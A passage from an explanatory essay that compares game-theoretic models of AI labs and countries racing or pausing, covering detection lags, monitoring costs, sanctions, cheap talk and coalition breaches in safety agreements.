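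The firms have to pause early. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the paper's formulas imply that two tied firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above it. Racing firms cover that distance in about an eighth of a time unit. Beyond it, the risk and lost growth from waiting for safety outweigh the benefit, so they race forever. A leader on the threshold will wait for a rival that is up to about 0.29 behind, but will race if its lead is larger.

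Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 then rules out racing as an equilibrium. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Safety research that makes the threshold rise faster helps firms hold back. But because a higher hazard also helps, research that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold could lead them to race by lowering the effective hazard.

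### The threat of a race

The firms can also support pacing with the harshest trigger strategy, in which any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 covers a broad class of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. It shows that permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if, at every capability level along the way, each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

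If the effective hazard is within the limit, racing is a best response to a rival that races, so the threat to race forever is credible. No credible threat is harsher, because a firm that races always gets at least the value of a joint race. If the effective hazard is above the limit, racing forever is not an equilibrium, but firms no longer need the threat to sustain pacing.

The proposition compares only the two joint outcomes because the rival sees a breach at once and can respond at once, so the breach brings no gain before the response. This is the case k = 0 in the two-lab inequality, which then requires only that mutual compliance give at least as high a payoff as mutual breach. The example meets this requirement, since 0.400 is more than 0.345, but racing is also an equilibrium.

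An agreement can also enforce itself without being safe. Suppose the hazard is constant, lies between the two cutoffs, and is low enough that r plus the hazard is less than α. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can then earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races above the threshold while the other waits, then they swap, and both race forever if either breaks the pattern. This form of cooperation carries a risk that pacing would have avoided. It cannot arise in the example, where r alone is larger than α.

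If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, even more elaborate threats can't sustain pacing from a level start on the threshold, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium from that start is an endless race.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. A rival learns about the model only at deployment, and only deployed models produce profit or danger. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race unseen for L units of time. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps when the rival starts racing.

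Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it can hold at every lag, because a firm does not want to race ahead of the threshold even while its rival paces. In the middle region, provided the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can hold only if the lag L is no longer than a critical lag L*.

Take the same parameters with a constant hazard of 0.9. While the rival is still pacing, the value of the cheating firm's profits shrinks at a rate of 2.4, after allowing for growth, discounting and the hazard. Once both are racing, it shrinks at 2.9. A breach is therefore worth

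1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9),

while pacing is worth 0.400 whatever the lag.

| Lag before the rival sees the breach | Value of a breach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives L* ≈ 0.61. At that lag, the cheating firm ends up about 0.30 ahead, and its profits are about 36 percent higher than at the same point in a race from a level start.

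L* falls to about 0.20 if the hazard is 0.7, to 0.09 if it is 0.6, and to zero at the lower cutoff of 0.5. So firms that consider the race only moderately dangerous would need to see each other's progress almost immediately.

Reading 0.61 as about seven months would be a mistake, because if the time unit were a year, the firms in the example would value a dollar of next year's profit at five cents today. The parameters show how the lag works but don't provide an estimate of how much secrecy a real agreement could tolerate.

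The lag corresponds to the gap between a company's best internal model and its best released one. A promise to test finished models for longer before release widens this gap, and unless the company also reveals what it is holding back, everyone has more time to cheat unseen during development. In the middle region, a long enough delay could undo the pacing agreement it was meant to support. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organization METR track it, which would shorten the lag without speeding up the release.

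This result depends on the assumption that undeployed models produce neither profit nor danger. If a company can use a hidden model for research, a breach is more tempting, which should shorten L*. But if the hidden model could also cause a disaster before release, the company would take on that risk sooner, which should make it more cautious.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same two economists, a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops its technology past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed the same. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

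Faster detection doesn't always help. If each firm trusts its rival only moderately, because the rival might be a type that never stops, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping then breaks down until detection becomes faster still. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned.

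### How far competing labs depart from a common pace

Gan models three competing labs to estimate how much they lose by failing to coordinate. Nobody in the model can respond to a breach. The labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

| | Labs race | One rule for all | One rule, at most 12 months' delay |
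|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capability research | 50% | 0.06% | 7.7% |
| Months to finish | 18 | 69 | 30 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% | 47% |

The rule sets the same research share for every lab and maximizes their combined payoff. A share of 0.06 percent nearly halts capability research. The labs still finish within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that AI speeds up research as it improves.

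Each lab departs from the common pace because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and because arriving early helps it win a commercial prize from the others. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that threshold, the hazard the lab ignores for 0.005, and the contest for the prize for 0.075.

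Removing the contest alone would cut capability research to 0.33 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already counted all the hazard their own research adds, removing the contest would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The effect depends on which problem is fixed first, because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. Neither figure alone therefore measures how much of the gap is due to competition.

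The racing speed is also an input to the model. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, choosing a level at which racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that labs would race this hard. For them to do so in the model, a one-year head start has to multiply a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by about 2.5.

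Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the chance to about 4 percent. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average across the two orders of removal, compared with 65 percent in the main case. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. Gan also counts hazard only until the final milestone, which favors plans that reach it safely but late.

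The two models differ on how much one cautious company can achieve. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which achieves about 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits for its rival can bring about permanent pacing.

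One reason is that Gan's labs can't respond to each other over time. Another is that each of his labs contributes a third of the hazard, so a lab that speeds up alone adds only part of the total danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, the danger depends only on the most advanced model, so a firm that races alone creates all of it and is fully exposed to it. Their assumption fits a disaster that only the most capable system could cause, while Gan's fits better if every lab's training runs carry their own risk of going wrong.

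Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and all the labs' research would move a single shared frontier, so each lab would take into account all the hazard its own research added. The labs would then slow to the coordinated pace. Publication is a stronger measure than letting rivals see each other's progress, because it removes the lead. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors could read the findings too.

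### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. If a third firm stayed outside a pacing agreement and kept racing, the other two could pace together and still end up far behind. Gan's results suggest that the number of labs matters even when every lab is in the same position. With the value of the prize and the strength of the contest held fixed, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

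The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. In the example, a firm that thinks the hazard is 0.4 expects 0.417 from a joint race and only 0.400 from pacing, so it races. A rival that is sure the hazard is 0.9 would prefer to pace if the other firm did too, but it does better by racing against a firm that always races, so one skeptical firm is enough to start a race. Disagreement on this scale is plausible. Besides the 75 percent figure, Gan cites a forecasting group's 25 percent for AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, though these numbers do not all measure the same thing. Beliefs may also change. A long period without an accident could persuade a firm that the hazard is low, and pacing could then collapse.

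The model assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same speed, g, whatever the firms do. Real companies do much of the research that would raise it, and a company has a reason to leave that research to its rivals if its own findings would make them safer too. If pausing freed researchers and computing power for safety work, g would rise and pacing would become easier, but if the best safety research needed more capable models, slowing down could lower g.

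In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power that labs devote to it, but he fixes that share instead of letting the labs choose it. When he raises it from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs respond by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when labs make the same safety effort under a common rule.

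Pacing also requires the firms to agree on where the threshold is. Under the trigger strategy, any departure starts a permanent race, so a firm that honestly believes current safety methods can handle its next model may start one if its rival disagrees. The Markov strategies allow for small disagreements. But if the hazard is again a constant 0.9, pacing fails when one firm places the threshold more than about 0.06 higher than the other does. The more cautious firm races to catch up, ends up so far above its own threshold that it is unwilling to wait out the gap, and keeps racing.

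## Models of agreements with monitoring and sanctions

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn of a breach after a fixed lag, at no cost. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that the parties have to pay for detection, and works out when an agreement is worth its cost. The parties are two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that might pause frontier AI development together.

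### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs are the same as those for A and B at the start. Each country gets 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for strategic control over AI. If both pause or both advance, each gets 2 of the 4. If one breaks out, advancing in secret while the other keeps the pause, it gets all 4 unless its rival responds in time. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. In a catastrophe, a country gets nothing for survival or control, but the 0.8 or 0.2 is still subtracted.

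| Outcome for one country | Expected value, less cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from savings on development.

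The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then decides whether to pause or advance without seeing the other's choice. If one breaks out and the monitors report it in time, the other can keep waiting or restart its own program, and restarting turns the breakout into an ordinary race. Gan assumes that the reports are always true and that both governments see them.

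### How much monitoring deters a breakout

A country that is thinking of breaking out compares a sure 2.5 with a gamble. If it escapes detection it gets 3.2, a gain of 0.7. If the monitors catch it in time it gets 1.0, a loss of 1.5. When the chance of detection is q, the gamble is no better than complying if

1.5q ≥ 0.7(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Such a modest chance is enough because a cheat has about twice as much to lose as to gain. The figure depends on the payoffs. If full control were worth 5 instead of 4, the required chance would be 39 percent.

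Gan measures monitoring by its intensity m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce if a country were cheating. Findings arrive at random, and they help only if they come within the response window w, the time in which the other country can still recover its position. The chance that no finding arrives in the window is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

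The temptation to break out is 0.383. For a 12-month window, the monitors need a rate of 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to catch a cheat.

A breakout at this threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring at this level works only by making cheating a slightly worse bet than complying, so it offers little protection against a government that overrates its chances or wants control more than its rival assumed. Reducing the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which, by Gan's figures, would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

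### How much monitoring the parties will pay for

Each country pays 27 times the intensity m, and will join only if what remains of its payoff is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. The ceiling is therefore

m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

With a 12-month window, deterrence needs only 0.0319. Each country spends 0.86 of its 1.5 gain on monitoring and keeps a payoff of 1.64, so the agreement passes both tests. But even if the countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time, so an agreement that both would join voluntarily can't provide much more security than that at these prices.

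Both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, which leaves each exactly indifferent between complying and breaking out. A small error in estimating the payoffs or the window could then lead one of them to cheat. Paying for somewhat more monitoring than the minimum would give them a margin for error, as long as they stay below the ceiling.

### Whether the other side would respond

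The calculation assumes that a country that learns of a breakout in time will restart its own program. Like A and B, it restarts because the payoff is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for waiting.

In Gan's breakdown of this comparison, restarting recovers half of the control. That is worth 2 if the country survives, or 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent chance that it doesn't. But the country also spends 0.6 more on development, and the extra 20 percentage points of risk reduce the value of survival itself by 0.2. It restarts because the gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8. With the other numbers unchanged, it would not restart if the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeded about 53 percent.

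That limit matters because the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's physical calibration is more dangerous than his payoff table implies. In that scenario, a race at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The leader would therefore rather wait than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less deadly, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the countries can sustain cooperation from then until month 10.4, but the model includes no way for them to sustain it during the first six months.

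A much safer race causes a different problem. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of the scenario's 75 percent, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they will pay for adequate monitoring only through month 0.1. Gan's agreement therefore works only if the race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but safe enough that a country would still join it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, extreme danger helps because a firm slows down to protect itself, without needing a threat. In Gan's model, countries still want to break out because whoever succeeds gains all the control.

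### A window that shrinks while both sides comply

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own, slower research.

Gan treats this catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting, as the leader's window for responding to a breakout. During the pause, neither side's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, which in the model doubles the speed of research every 12 months. A secret program that starts later in the pause therefore closes the same gap faster.

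| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The deterrence and participation bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but they would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. The agreement fails even though neither side has cheated and the gap between them is the same as on the first day.

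A fixed inspection standard can fail sooner. A rule that monitors must detect a breakout within a year suits the start of the pause. But if the follower breaks out at month 12 and the monitors detect it ten months later, the monitors have met the rule even though the follower caught up with the leader 8.61 months after breaking out. Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

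These dates may be too optimistic, because Gan examines each review date separately. The payoff of 2.5 for cooperating at month 6 applies only if the pause runs its course. If both governments foresee that it will collapse at month 18.9, cooperating at month 6 is worth less than 2.5, and the agreement could unravel earlier by the backward induction described above. Gan doesn't solve a game with repeated renewals, and notes that renewals could also help, since a longer future gives each side more to lose.

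### What would make the agreement last longer

Cooperation can last longer when monitoring is cheaper. At half the cost, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8. Gan plans for a 36-month pause, so only 4.2 months then remain, too few for the follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. Cooperation therefore lasts through the whole period in which a breakout could succeed. At double the cost, the agreement cannot start, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months and have 12.

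The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent in the payoff table, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. This makes breaking out less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

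In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research might encourage racing by making it less dangerous. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that the extra research makes only cooperation safer. That assumption is generous, since a country that breaks out in the second year keeps what it learned in the first.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and none of these dates is a forecast. He reports that Anthropic's Claude helped with the algebra, code and editing, and that he checked all of its output. Readers can verify the payoffs and the two bounds by hand. The catch-up times depend on his equations for how fast each side progresses, which use inputs that nobody has measured.

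### From two countries to two companies

Much of the logic applies to companies. Two developers that promise to pause would also need to detect hidden work in time, for example through evaluators embedded in each other's offices. They would have to agree on who pays, and each would have to believe that the other would respond to a violation. Their computing power would probably keep growing during the pause.

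The windows in Gan's example are harder to apply to other cases because the follower is weak. Its own research produces only what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. If it had as much computing power as the leader and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, that agreement could never start.

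Leading AI companies are closer to each other than that. In Epoch AI's data, the median leader since early 2024 stayed on top for about seven weeks. When two rivals are level, any secret progress puts one ahead, so Gan asks how long a lead must be to be decisive. If it must be six months, no agreement can start at the baseline cost. If it must be 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. But a company that gains a lead of a few weeks is unlikely to win anything like full control, so the temptation in the payoff table probably overstates what it would gain from an ordinary release.

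The costs change too. Suppose each company has finished a model and promised not to use it for further research while evaluators test it. Pausing no longer saves the 0.6 in development costs, because both have already spent it. Gan doesn't study this case, but his formulas cover it:

| | Costs still to come | Costs already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating instead of racing | 1.5 | 0.9 |
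| Gain from an undetected breakout | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Chance of detection needed | 32% | 59% |
| Monitoring needed for a 12-month window | 0.0319 | 0.0745 |
| Most monitoring the parties will pay for | 0.0556 | 0.0333 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the agreement fails from the first day, and it would fail even if monitoring cost half as much. The threat to respond becomes more credible, since responding now costs no more than waiting, but this doesn't offset the larger temptation. The release problem therefore also appears in this model, which Gan built for a different purpose.

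A two-party model can also be misleading about how others will react. In Gan's separate model, suppose competing labs are all racing at the same speed and one slows slightly. With two labs, the other also slows a little. With three, the others slow only if the commercial prize is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and they speed up if it is less than that. A pact between two companies might therefore lead a third to speed up.

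Finally, monitoring can deter only what an agreement forbids. The White House Accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so an auditor would have no breach to report if a lab sped up. Gan adds that the audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work.

### Commitments among players who copy success

The governments in Gan's model calculate their best responses. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players don't have to calculate anything. Each of the 100 players follows a fixed strategy until it switches to another. Players tend to copy others who earn more, so successful strategies spread, and occasionally a player tries a strategy at random.

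The players race in pairs, and a race takes about 100 steps. A safe player pays 1 per round and advances one step, while an unsafe player pays nothing and advances 1.5 steps. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, which the players split equally if they finish together. If an unsafe player wins, a disaster may destroy everything it has earned. The disaster doesn't hurt the rival, so the model fits a product failure that ruins its maker better than a catastrophe that everyone suffers.

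Ignoring the small income that players earn along the way, two safe players average 50 each per round, and two unsafe players average 75 each before allowing for disaster. An unsafe player that meets a safe one averages 150 before disaster and leaves its rival with nothing. As a group, players do better by being safe if the risk of disaster is above about 33 percent. But a player facing a safe rival gains by being unsafe until the risk reaches about 67 percent, and copying favors unsafe play until the risk is about 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 percent the dilemma zone. Below 33 percent, the players are better off taking the risk, so punishing them for it does harm.

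Matching a rival's behavior doesn't solve the dilemma. An earlier paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), adds a player that begins safely and then copies its rival's previous move, but this makes no difference. After one round the unsafe rival is half a step ahead, and if both then move at the same speed, the rival wins the whole prize. Gan's threat to restart works because a timely response recovers half the control, but when even a brief lead is decisive, a punisher has to slow its rival down.

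The 2021 model lets two players agree before the race that both will be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and it brings five strategies into competition:

| Strategy | Accepts the agreement? | If both accept | If either refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no punishing | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe, punishes violators | Yes | Safe, and slows a violator | Unsafe |
| False promise | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
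| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe without an agreement | No | – | Safe |

Punishment slows both the violator and the player that punishes it. Only players who have accepted the agreement can be punished. A player that openly takes risks instead of accepting is free to race, but the players who wanted an agreement will then race against it. Refusing therefore leads to a race, as it does in Gan's game.

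The paper's main result is that voluntary agreements preserve risk-taking where it benefits the group, because players are free to refuse them. When Han and colleagues let players punish all unsafe behavior, punishment that sets the punisher back little and the target a lot also suppresses this beneficial risk-taking at low risk. With voluntary agreements, players who openly take risks dominate at low risk, safe players who punish dominate in the first part of the dilemma zone, and players who are safe without an agreement dominate at high risk. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives a more general reason why commitments can spread. A large enough penalty drives out false promises, and players who keep their promises outperform those who refuse to make them, because only the promise-keepers cooperate with one another.

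The sanction has to slow the violator much more than the punisher. In the favorable case, the punisher loses 0.3 of its speed and the violator loses 1. If both lose 1, some players who make false promises survive.

### Who punishes, and whether they would want to

| | Who punishes | Who pays | Is punishing a best response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | The other country, by restarting its program | Both pay for monitoring in advance, and the punisher bears the costs and risks of racing | Yes, if racing pays more than waiting |
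| Han and colleagues, peer sanctions | The player that kept the agreement | The punisher, in lost speed | Only if slowing the violator is cheap |
| Han and colleagues, institutional sanctions | An outside body | Nobody in the model | The model leaves this out |

Gan requires the threat to be credible. In the evolutionary model, a player with the punishing strategy punishes whether or not the player benefits. The speeds show when a player free to choose would also punish.

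In the favorable case, punishment cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher then wins a race it would otherwise have lost, so punishing is its best response. If punishing instead slows the punisher by a full unit, it stops moving, and the violator continues at 0.5 and wins after about 198 rounds instead of 67. The punisher gets none of the prize either way, but punishing lowers its income during the race from about 0.6 a round to −1. A player that could reconsider would let the violation pass. When punishment slows the violator by one unit, punishing is the better choice only if it slows the punisher by less than about half a unit.

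In the model, punishment deters violations even when it also harms the punisher, because a violator that takes three times as long to win earns only about a third as much per round. But deterrence depends on the threat of punishment, and a company acting in its own interest would not carry out that threat. Accepting the sanction in advance solves this problem only if the sanction is automatic or someone else imposes it. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts for this, but the agreement would then no longer be self-enforcing.

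It is also unclear how one AI company would slow another this much. In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to share knowledge and collaborate. Refusing to collaborate might matter to a small developer that depends on partners, but it would probably have less effect between leading competitors that already share little.

Punishment has a free-rider problem even when it burdens the punisher only slightly. When everyone complies, players willing to punish earn exactly as much as those who aren't, so the willingness to punish can gradually disappear. False promises then become profitable again. In an agreement among six companies, each might hope that another will respond to a breach, but a company with only one partner knows that nobody else will.

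An outside institution avoids that problem but needs money. In the 2021 model, the institution slows violators at no cost. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021), players who join the agreement share a fee for maintaining the institution, which has a fixed budget per player. It can spend this budget on rewarding players who join, and on either rewarding those who comply or punishing those who don't. Given a sufficient budget, rewarding compliance produces more cooperation than punishing violations, and using part of the budget to reward joining increases cooperation further.

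To meet the compliance condition in Han's model, a reward or a punishment has to exceed what a player saves by cheating, so neither has an advantage there. But a reward also raises a member's payoff, which helps meet the participation condition, whereas a punishment that nobody triggers leaves that payoff unchanged. Rewards may be much more expensive, though, because the institution has to pay them every time someone complies, while a punishment that deters everyone costs little to keep in reserve. Han's comparison leaves out this saving because it gives both the same budget per player.

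## Why an agreement that passes the test can still fail

In the models so far, an agreement enforces itself if each party does best by complying when the others comply. This leaves open how a party comes to believe the others will comply, which matters a lot when the party would lose a lot by being wrong.

### A promise that reveals nothing

Robert Aumann's work in 1974 linked equilibrium to self-enforcing agreements, but in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) he argued that the link is weaker than it looks. He used a game with the payoffs below, applied here to two labs that each have a finished model.

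| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A releases | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 9 by holding back and 8 by releasing. The same is true for B, so a promise to hold back passes the best-response test. But if A expects B to release, A gets 7 by releasing and 0 by holding back. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hold back and also for both to release, much as racing and pacing coexist in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

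Suppose the labs meet and promise each other to hold back. A wants B to hold back even if A plans to release, because B's restraint raises A's payoff from 0 to 9 if A holds back and from 7 to 8 if A releases. A would therefore make the promise whether or not it planned to keep it, so B learns nothing about A's plans from it. Aumann concluded that such an agreement is not self-enforcing, even though neither side would gain by breaking it alone.

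If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 9p from holding back and 8p + 7(1 − p) from releasing. Holding back is at least as good as releasing only if p is 7/8 or more. If A is 80 percent sure that B will hold back, it expects 7.2 from holding back and 7.8 from releasing. A therefore releases, even though it would prefer that both labs hold back and thinks B probably will.

The confidence a party needs is the loss from trusting wrongly, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from trusting rightly. In Aumann's game the loss is 7 and the gain is 1, so a lab needs to be seven-eighths sure of its rival. If a lab that waited alone got 5 instead of 0, the loss would be only 2, and the lab would need to be only two-thirds sure.

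As a result, a promise to delay a release can pass the best-response test and still work only between labs that trust each other a great deal. In the earlier two-lab example, a breach puts 36 of future cooperation at risk. Suppose a lab that complies while its rival breaches ends up 7 worse off than if it had breached too. If the promise requires a safety test that the lab could save 5 by skipping, complying is better by 31 when the rival complies, so the lab needs to be only about 18 percent sure that its rival will comply. If the promise delays a release worth 35, complying is better by only 1 when the rival complies. This promise also passes the best-response test, but the lab needs to be 87.5 percent sure.

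### What talk can still do

The main reply comes from the economist Joseph Farrell. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties of a statement about one's plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's game, "I will hold back" is self-committing but not self-signaling. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Farrell thought that listeners should believe a self-committing statement, while Aumann required both properties.

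Aumann and Farrell disagree partly because they picture the speaker differently. Aumann's speaker may have already decided to release before choosing what to say, while Farrell's is still undecided. If the undecided speaker expects the listener to believe the promise and hold back, the speaker does best by holding back too, so the promise can create the expectations that make it worth keeping. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Farrell's concession that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the player chooses a move before a message. The order also mattered in Charness's laboratory games.

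An AI company that signs a pledge before training its next model is closer to Farrell's speaker, while one that repeats the pledge after setting a launch date, booking computing capacity and briefing customers is closer to Aumann's. Rivals most want reassurance in the last weeks before a launch, when a pledge is the weakest evidence of what the company will do.

The problem remains when the game is repeated. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm telling its competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both would then use trigger strategies, the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same proposal, because it profits for as long as its rival holds back. In the two-lab example, a lab that persuades its rival to wait and then makes a release worth 35 gets 45 in that quarter, compared with 6 in an open race. The race that follows is the same in both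 cases, so the lab gains 39 from the false promise.

Farrell and Rabin note that such an invitation would be self-signaling if the punishment left a cheater sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. A lab would then have no reason to propose an agreement it meant to break. But the usual threat between AI companies is only a return to racing.

Even so, Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would do a good deal to help players reach the better outcome. They point out that antitrust law disapproves of competitors talking about prices, which would make little sense if such talk never helped them collude. By contrast, the game theorist John Harsanyi came to disregard whether an equilibrium was better for everyone. He and Reinhard Selten had used two criteria to choose between equilibria, higher payoffs for everyone and lower risk. Charness quotes Harsanyi as saying in 1995 that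 Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to drop the first and consider only risk.

The two positions are compatible. Talk seems most likely to help when the parties need only moderate confidence in each other. If they need to be 97 percent sure, even a sincere promise may not be enough.

### When two of three parties breach together

The best-response test checks only whether each party would gain by breaching alone. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) argues that passing this test is necessary for self-enforcement but not sufficient, because parties that can talk can also plan a breach together.

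Suppose labs A, B and C agree to hold back their models until outside evaluators approve them, and each gets 10 if all comply. A lab that releases alone gets only 8, because the other two respond. No lab wants to breach alone, so the agreement passes the test. But A and B have a reason to breach together, because each would then get 12, since C can do little in response by itself. If either would get only 5 by going back to waiting while the other releases, neither will back out of their plan.

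Because of that last condition, an agreement can be coalition-proof even if some group could gain by breaking it, as long as some of the group's members would gain more by abandoning the group's plan. Suppose A and B plan to break the agreement together, but A could do better by letting B release alone and then reporting it. B would have little reason to join, so the plan would not threaten the agreement.

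Monitoring can create such opportunities. If A and B host each other's evaluators, each can overlook the other's shortcuts in exchange for the same favor, and C then sees two clean reports. Gan's two-country model doesn't cover this case because its monitors are always truthful.

The parties can also weaken an agreement together. If all three labs would earn more under a lighter safety test, they can adopt one, and no member has a reason to punish the change. The public would bear some of the extra risk but has no say. An agreement that is secure against every group of its members may therefore still be changed over time to suit them.

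### When the wronged party would rather forgive

The threat of endless racing is credible in that neither lab would want to hold back alone, but both would prefer to cooperate again. In the two-lab example, cooperating again is worth 100 to each lab, and racing forever is worth 60. The lab that shipped early can apologize and propose starting over, and the wronged lab gains 40 by agreeing.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt threats to end cooperation forever. If players believe that cooperation is possible, they are unlikely to give it up permanently because one of them cheated once, and a player that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. If the labs in the example resume cooperation after one quarter of racing, a lab that breaches the agreement loses only 3.6 of future value, so it would gain even from skipping the safety test, which saves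 it 5.

Gan's two-country game has the same gap. Its test of whether a country would restart development takes the rival's advance as given, but if the two governments could talk after the discovery, both might prefer to return to the pause.

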